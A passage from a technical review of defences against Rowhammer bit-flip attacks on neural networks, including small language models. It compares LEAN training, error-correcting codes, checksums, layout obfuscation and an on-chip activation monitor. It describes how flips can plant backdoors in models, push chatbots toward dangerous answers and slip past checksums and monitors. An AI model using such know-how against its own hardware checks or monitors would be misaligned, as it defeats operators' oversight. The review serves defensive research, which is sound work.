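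| Training | Accuracy | Weights above the threshold | Loss increase, worst 100 flips | Loss increase, original top 1,000 | Average flip step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 | 0.0069 | 1.00 |
| Tail term only | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 | 0.0061 | 0.99 |
| Tail term only, λ = 400 | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 | 0.0062 | 1.07 |
| Range term only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 | 0.0019 | 0.51 |
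| Penalty on all gradients | 94.5% | 0.64% | 0.026 | 0.0058 | 1.02 |
| Both terms (LEAN) | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 | 0.0014 | 0.51 |

Used alone, the tail term masks gradients. With λ = 400, the estimated tail was just over a third of its size in the ordinary network, but the worst flips did exactly as much damage in both. This is probably because lowering g doesn't change the ½hΔ² part of the second-order formula, which can dominate for a step as large as a sign flip.

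The range term accounted for most of the reduction in damage. It halved the average flip step and cut the damage from flipping the original top 1,000 weights by 72%, with no loss of accuracy. If curvature matters, damage should fall by more than the step, because halving Δ reduces ½hΔ² to a quarter. The steps in the most sensitive layers may also have shrunk by more than the average. The tail term fails alone, but adding it to the range term lowered the damage by about another quarter.

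Penalising the squared size of all gradients had little effect at the largest setting that kept accuracy within a point. At three times that setting, accuracy fell to 88% and the tail did not improve.

### Survival without an error-correcting code

The attack tests used progressive bit search on the same ResNet-18, once with no further protection and once with an error-correcting code over the most sensitive 1% of weights. One of the competing defences, weight clipping-aware training (WCAT), is the method most similar to LEAN's range term. *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges* (Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) designed WCAT to learn the smallest quantization range for each layer that preserves performance. The table gives accuracy after each number of flips, and guessing would score 10%.

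| Training | No code: 10 flips | 25 | 50 | With 1% code: 200 flips | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 17 | 10 |
| Piecewise clustering | 44 | 11 | 10 | 33 | 22 | 14 |
| Hessian-aware | 44 | 11 | 10 | 31 | 22 | 14 |
| Forget and Rewire | 16 | 10 | 10 | 95 | 45 | 12 |
| WCAT | 80 | 48 | 18 | 95 | 94 | 75 |
| LEAN, range term only | 79 | 25 | 10 | 95 | 77 | 49 |
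| LEAN, λ = 10 | 77 | 30 | 10 | 94 | 93 | 16 |
| LEAN, λ = 40 | 81 | 36 | 10 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

Without a code, LEAN delays the collapse in accuracy but does not prevent it. After ten flips, the LEAN network still classified 81% of the pictures correctly, about twice as many as the ordinary network, but after 50 its accuracy was no better than chance. WCAT did slightly better at 25 and 50 flips. An attacker who can flip any bit moves on to the next most damaging one, and shrinking the tail tenfold still left about 13,000 highly sensitive weights.

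Some networks trained with the penalty in their last epochs withstood more bit flips. One that had the penalty for its last 20 epochs kept 91% accuracy after 25 flips and 53% after 50. The matching network without the penalty fell to 11% after 25 flips.

The comparison leaves out RA-BNN, the binary network that had withstood more than a thousand flips without any code, though it used a smaller ResNet and started with lower accuracy. As with Hessian-aware training, the other defences were trained for ten epochs in a common setup, so the results may understate their effectiveness.

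### Survival with a code over 1% of the weights

The results change once a code covers the most sensitive 1% of weights. Rahaman and Bhunia chose a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that adds check bits to a block of data so that a decoder can find and repair errors. Each codeword has 127 bits, 43 of them data, and the decoder can repair up to 12 wrong bits. The code protects only the top four bits of each covered weight. Its check bits replace the lowest bits of insensitive weights, so the model takes up no extra memory.

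With this protection, LEAN at λ = 40 kept 94% accuracy through 300 flips in each of three training runs. Two of the three also survived 500 flips, and the third fell to chance accuracy. The code removes the attacker's best targets, and LEAN makes the next best much less damaging. In the ordinary network, attacks on the weights just outside the protected 1% still ruined it within 200 flips.

These figures depend on the assumption that an attacker can't build up more than 12 errors in one codeword before the next correction. On that basis, Rahaman and Bhunia's simulation treated every flip in a protected bit as repaired, without running a decoder. If the attacker could concentrate flips, 13 would defeat a codeword and expose roughly ten sensitive weights, and 500 could defeat as many as 38 codewords.

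How realistic the assumption is depends on how the weights are grouped into codewords. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, actually decoded a different code after 500 guided flips. The flips overloaded 9 to 49 codewords when neighbouring weights shared a codeword, but none in five of six settings when a secret key scattered those weights across codewords.

Apart from the three runs at λ = 40, most results come from a single training run and a single attack, and such results can vary widely. After 200 flips, the table's ordinary ResNet-18 with a 1% code had dropped to 26% accuracy, but another, used as the control for the experiment with late training epochs, kept 93%. The difference between these two undefended networks is as large as the apparent benefit of some of the defences.

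Survival in this test is also an imperfect measure of real damage. The network with only the tail term at λ = 400 held 91% through 300 flips under the code, even though its worst flips were as harmful as those in the ordinary network. The network with only the range term had fallen to 77% after 300 flips, although that term reduced real damage far more.

A smaller tail can also reduce the amount of code a network needs. Rahaman and Bhunia required 95% accuracy with 6% of the protected bits flipped at random, and no loss of accuracy after 25 guided flips. The ordinary ResNet-18 met both requirements with a code on 20% of its weights, which added check bits equal to 18% of the weight bits. LEAN at λ = 10 needed a code on 5.3% of its weights, with check bits equal to 4.8%, or 3.7 times fewer. Much of the difference comes from requiring no loss. With a code on 12.5% of its weights and check bits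 equal to 11.5%, the ordinary network lost half a point.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with LEAN and the code "holds" 83% after 100 flips and 72% after 200, compared with 69% and 41% for the ordinary network. These are presumably percentages of the original accuracy, since both networks started at 69.9%.

### Attacks on a single class

LEAN was less consistent against T-BFA, an attack that makes a network mistake one class for another. With 30 bit flips, the attack's success rates were as follows.

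| Data and network | Ordinary, no code | Ordinary, with 1% code | LEAN, no code | LEAN, with 1% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 92.7% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 86.1% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 75.3% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

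On CIFAR-10, LEAN helped even without the code. The code alone did almost nothing for the ordinary ResNet-18, but combined with LEAN it nearly stopped the attack. The benefit was modest with a hundred classes and absent on the two ImageNet ResNets. Rahaman and Bhunia attribute this to the last layer, where each class has its own weights. With a thousand classes, each class's weights affect only a small part of the average loss, so they rank too low for the penalty or the code to cover them.

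### Fewer bits and larger models

The size of the tail also depends on how the network stores its weights. Rahaman and Bhunia built a compact format that keeps the most sensitive weights at 8 bits and most of the others at 3, for an average of 3.29 bits. With so few bits, a sign flip changes almost any weight by about its full size, so nearly the whole network becomes sensitive. Under the 1% code, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in this format fell to 14% accuracy after 100 flips. Adding a second code to cover the sign bits of the remaining weights kept accuracy at 90% after 500 flips.

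The evidence for language models is preliminary. The tests covered three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, each trained for one epoch on a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The tail shrank by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3. The largest reduction, on Llama-3.2-1B with λ = 10, raised perplexity from 11.5 to 14.0. Using λ = 3 instead shrank the tail by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity to 12.1.

Without a code, ten sign flips pushed the perplexity of all three models above a million, with or without LEAN. These are the results with a 1% code:

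| Model | Training | Before attack | 10 flips | 20 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 12.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 122 | 210 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LEAN, λ = 3 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Ordinary | 14.3 | 29.5 | Over a million | Over a million | Over a million |
| Qwen2-0.5B | LEAN, λ = 10 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 115 | Over a million | Over a million |
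| Qwen2-1.5B | Ordinary | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | Over a million | Over a million |
| Qwen2-1.5B | LEAN, λ = 3 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 16.3 | Over a million | Over a million |

With LEAN, only Llama-3.2-1B stayed below a perplexity of 100 for clearly more bit flips, though the first 20 flips did more harm than in the ordinary model. Qwen2-0.5B improved slightly, and Qwen2-1.5B, the largest model, did not improve. Rahaman and Bhunia think λ was too high for Qwen2-1.5B, because the penalty raised its perplexity by about two points before any attack.

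Outlier channels may be another reason. In the image networks, LEAN worked mainly by shortening flip steps that a few large weights had lengthened. In the language models that Liu and Chen examined, the critical weights stood out because they multiply large activations, and shortening the flip step does not shrink those activations.

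## What a higher flip count buys against real memory faults, 2025 and 2026

Most tests of defences let the attacker flip any chosen bit, which real memory rarely allows. The cells that can flip differ from chip to chip, and an attempt to flip one often flips others too. The value of raising the number of flips needed to damage a model from one to tens or hundreds therefore depends on how many bits an attacker can flip and how well they can choose which ones.

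### How many flips graphics memory yields

Rowhammer began as a problem of ordinary computer memory, but most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory chips. The first results on these chips suggested that flips would be scarce. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight flips across four memory banks (separate sections of memory) on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card with error correction turned off. A single flip still cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80%. It hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight. Quantization limits this kind of fault, but spreading weight sensitivity does not.

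*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found 57,247 different flips in four banks of an A6000, where the 2025 method found 22. Across four models of workstation card, it produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer results. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would occupy memory with roughly 750,000 flippable cells at the A6000's new rate and about 100 at the old one.

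These rates undermine safety estimates based on the time each flip takes. Rakin, Yang and colleagues calculated that 5,000 flips against their binary network would take about seven months. The most vulnerable card in the 2026 tests, the A5000, produced almost 3,600 new flips an hour, or 5,000 in about an hour and a half. But those flips occurred wherever the memory had weak cells, while a guided attack on a network has to flip particular bits.

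Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory. HBM is the stacked memory in data-centre processors such as the A100 and H100. These results don't prove that the cards are immune, because the count on one model of card rose from 22 flips to 57,247.

Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 could flip. If an attacker flipped all of these cells without knowing what they held, the result would resemble random faults at a bit error rate of about 4 in 100,000. Liu and Chen's revised rotation had no failures in random tests at about seven times that rate. Spreading should therefore protect 8-bit weights well against a blind attacker, unless the weak cells are clustered where they do unusual harm.

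That protection does not extend to the scales and other high-precision values. Abumandour and colleagues target those values, and they point out that memory with fewer flippable cells hinders their attack less than it hinders one that searches for particular bits.

### Many flips, few of them chosen

Researchers disagree about whether attacks that need many flips are realistic. Li, Meng and colleagues write in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping several bits at once is highly difficult in practice, and their backdoor attack, OneFlip, needs only one flip. *ObfusBFA* likewise argues that attacks that target many bits are unlikely to succeed on real hardware. Tests on real memory suggest that attackers can produce many flips but have difficulty choosing which bits flip.

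*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined three 8-gigabyte modules of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, from three manufacturers. The share of memory pages containing cells that flipped reproducibly was 7.1% in one module, 36.7% in another and 60.9% in the third.

On these modules, attacks that were precise in theory caused many unintended flips. The attack from *Don't Knock!* is designed to make one flip per page, but on one module it made 3,409 flips in 112 pages of a VGG-16 network. OneFlip also had unintended effects on the most vulnerable module, where it lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy from 90.2% to 64.2% and its backdoor worked on only 66.7% of inputs with the trigger.

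Extra flips don't hinder an attacker who wants to ruin a model, but they can expose a backdoor by lowering the model's general accuracy. The ROBBIN attack avoids this by planning around every flip that a given memory module will produce. It planted backdoors in 8-bit networks with 70 to 434 real flips and reached a success rate of about 90% on all three modules. The 8-bit ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%.

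The trigger pattern alone fooled the unaltered 8-bit ResNet-20 in 62% of cases, so the flips account for only part of the success rate. The experiment still shows that a defence cannot assume hundreds of flips are physically impossible.

Requiring more flips can still make an attack much harder when the flips have to hit particular places. In the earlier rotation example, an attacker needed 64 sign flips, all in the right direction, to disturb one output as much as a single flip did before rotation. A memory page holds 4,096 8-bit weights, enough to include every weight feeding that output if the model stores them together. On the most vulnerable module, the ROBBIN attack on VGG-16 averaged about 20 flips per page. If those flips fell evenly over the eight bit positions, only two or three would hit sign bits, far fewer than the 64 needed.

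However, an attacker can also spread flips across the whole model instead of concentrating on one output. Guided search pushed some rotated models past the damage threshold this way with 79 or 99 flips. That search could choose any weight bit, so it would probably need more flips if limited to the weak cells of a real memory module. The hardware studies do not show how many more, because GPUHammer and ROBBIN attacked ordinary networks, and GPUThor measured the memory and broke into the host computer without attacking a model.

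Spreading could even make backdoors harder to notice. If it makes unintended flips less harmful, a backdoored model may keep more of its normal accuracy. Roy and colleagues did not test networks defended this way, so this still needs to be checked.

Attackers may also want a model to keep working while it gives harmful answers. In October 2026, CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on new research into such attacks, which target the hardware that runs major AI models. Tests that count flips until perplexity passes 100 do not measure this harm, because a model could give dangerous answers in fluent text while its perplexity stays low.

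### What error correction leaves for the attacker

Workstation cards like the A6000 have optional error correction that stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It repairs one flipped bit per 16-byte block and detects two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip of a different bit. The error correction then flips that correct bit, leaving four wrong bits without raising an alarm.

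With error correction off, the four cards in the GPUThor tests produced almost 190,000 flips, but only 387 pairs and two triples of flips fell within the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues then repeated the test with error correction on, using the A6000, the only card where they could do so. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent corruption. The detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each stopped every program on the card until a reset.

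With error correction, an attacker who wants to alter a model unnoticed therefore had only one usable event, which changed four bits, instead of tens of thousands of flips. This makes it far more useful to raise the number of flips needed to ruin a model. One silent corruption in the right place is enough to ruin a model with a single point of failure, but an attacker who needs 50 chosen flips would need at least 13 such events, all in useful places.

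Neither protection keeps the service running, since an attacker can crash it repeatedly. Lin and colleagues also gained administrator control of the host computer with error correction on. *ObfusBFA* notes that an attacker with full privileges can overwrite memory directly, so the number of flips a model can withstand no longer matters.

Another option is to store the model only in memory pages without known weak cells. When Roy and colleagues did this with an 8-bit ResNet-20, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 62%, the rate the trigger achieved alone, and accuracy recovered from 86% to 91%. On their three modules, this restriction would make between 7.1% and 60.9% of the memory unavailable for the model's weights. It also requires a complete map of the weak cells in each module.

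### Checksums, hidden check bits, moving targets and monitors

Several defences designed for neural networks work without changing weight sensitivity. RADAR, which Liu and Chen tested alongside rotation, uses checksums. According to *ObfusBFA*, it divides each layer's weights into groups and computes a 2-bit signature for each group. While the model runs, it recomputes the signatures and compares them with the originals. With groups of 512 8-bit weights, for example, the signatures would add about 0.05% to the model's size.

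A two-bit signature cannot identify which bit changed, so the system has to discard the group or reload it from a clean copy. The signature also has only four possible values, so some combinations of flips leave it unchanged. Two bit changes were enough to reproduce Liu and Chen's traced failures despite RADAR.

SANAI, by Rahaman and colleagues, repairs weights exactly. It finds the most fragile layers by injecting faults and protects the top bits of those layers' weights with an error-correcting code. As with the code used alongside LEAN, the check bits replace low-order bits elsewhere in the model, in this case in less sensitive layers. A secret key determines how weights are scattered across codewords and how the check bits are hidden. In the version for language models, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights and can repair 12 errors, so it could repair the damage if an attacker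 flipped the sign bits of all 12 weights.

SANAI restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to 94.9% after 500 guided bit flips had reduced it to 10.1%. SANAI also kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of the bits in the protected layers were flipped at random. In a chip design, the checking circuit took up 0.41% of the area and caused no delays.

The random-fault results assume that the layers holding the check bits stay intact, though real faults may also hit those layers. In the language-model version, each codeword has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, and the code can repair up to 12 errors. At an error rate of 12%, the protected bits contain about six errors on average. If the check bits had the same error rate, the average for the whole codeword would be about 16, which is more than the code can repair.

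To make an attacker's bit flips miss their targets, ObfusBFA inserts a random number of inactive neurons and layers each time the model loads. These shift the real weights to new positions in memory without changing the output. The defence assumes that the attacker may know the original model and the method but not the random layout. *ObfusBFA* suggests changing the layout about every ten minutes.

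In one test, ten flips that had reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1% did no damage once the layout had changed. After 156 flips, the protected network's accuracy was still 69.5%. When an attacker also flipped bits near each original target, a ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 84.4% to between 75 and 77%. The defence adds about 5 to 7% to the running time in most of these tests. It does not repair bits that have already been flipped.

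*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's behaviour by adding counters to the processor that measure the activations in each layer, such as the share that are near zero. A small classifier on the same chip looks for patterns that suggest tampering. If it finds one, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and resets any weights far outside their normal range to the layer's average.

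Detection rates reached 98% on image models and ranged from 74 to 95% on language models. Repair worked much better on image models. After an attack with 15 flips, a ResNet-18 recovered from 0.1% to 67.4% accuracy, close to its original 69.8%. Llama-3.2-1B recovered only from 22% to 27%, far below its original 67.3%.

Some of the repair figures conflict. An attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.3%, and one set of results gives 94.1% after repair while another gives 46.9%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the intact network scored 93.1% and replacing weights with an average should not raise accuracy above that.

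### How the protections compare

The table includes Liu and Chen's rotation for comparison. The time and memory costs come from different models and machines.

| Protection | What must stay safe | What happens after a flip | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU error correction | No block of 16 bytes may suffer three flips | Repairs one flip, stops the card after two | 6.25% | About 10% |
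| RADAR | The original signatures | Flags the damaged group | 2 bits per group | Recomputing the signatures |
| SANAI | The key and the layers with the check bits | Restores the protected bits | None | None in the chip design |
| ObfusBFA | The random layout | Leaves the flip in place | At most about 4% | About 5–7% |
| BARE-AI | The on-chip monitor and its firmware | Raises an alarm and resets outlying weights | A few kilobytes on the chip | 6–10% |
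| Rotation | The scales and the rotation data | Leaves the flip in place, with less effect | 0.1–0.6% | 0.5–14% |

BARE-AI's assumption is the easiest to justify under Rowhammer, because its monitor sits in on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. ObfusBFA and SANAI rely on secrets, so their protection weakens if an attacker learns the layout or the key. Rotation needs no secret, but it assumes that the scales stay intact, and they usually sit in the same memory as the weights.

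The published results cannot be used to rank the defences by effectiveness, because the studies tested different faults. SANAI's tests injected random errors only into the protected layers. ObfusBFA's tests flipped bits at the positions that weights had occupied before the layout changed, and its comparison with other defences reuses figures from those defences' papers. BARE-AI's detection rates come from software that imitated the counters, while its hardware overhead comes from a separate chip design. Liu and Chen let the attacker read the rotated weights and search them directly, which is a harder test than flipping bits at outdated positions.

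Overheads are also hard to compare when protections do different things. Rahaman and colleagues argue that BARE-AI scales better than error correction because its overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, while an error-correcting code needs more check bits to repair more errors. But the code restores the original values, which BARE-AI often cannot do for language models.

### Combining spreading with other protections

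Spreading and ObfusBFA should work well together. ObfusBFA makes targeted flips behave more like random ones, but a random flip can still ruin a model if it hits a critical bit. Rotation makes this rarer. With both defences in place, an attacker would have to find the weights in their new positions and flip more bits.

LEAN worked best with a selective error-correcting code, but spreading sensitivity by rotation may reduce such a code's benefit. Suppose one of four weights multiplies a single large activation of 64. Protecting that weight removes the danger. If a rotation turns the activation into 32 in all four channels, protecting one weight leaves the other three exposed, each half as sensitive as the original. A code that covers every weight avoids this problem.

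Spreading may also make attacks harder for a monitor to detect. BARE-AI detects attacks through changes in activations, which spreading is meant to make smaller. In tests, it detected 95 to 98% of flips in the exponent of a floating-point weight, but only 70 to 75% of flips in the mantissa, which cause much smaller changes. However, an attack that needs more flips may be easier to detect. With random flips, the detection rate rose from 91.3% for one flip to 97.4% for eight.

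RADAR's signatures depend only on the stored bits, so spreading should not affect how well they detect changes, as long as the developer computes them after rotating or rewiring the model. These predictions follow from how the methods work, and a test that combines them would have to confirm the predictions.

### Protection in practice

The published advice to owners of vulnerable cards concerns the hardware, not the model. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which Nvidia pointed to error correction as a remedy for GPUHammer. TechSpot reports that error correction reduces a card's performance by roughly 10%. After GPUThor, the researchers advised owners to avoid sharing a card between customers, restrict untrusted programs and watch the error counters.

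The evidence for Forget and Rewire, Rotated Robustness and LEAN comes from research experiments, not from documented use in a commercial service. An operator could use such a defence without announcing it. Some operators may have one by accident if they use QuaRot or a similar rotation to compress their models.
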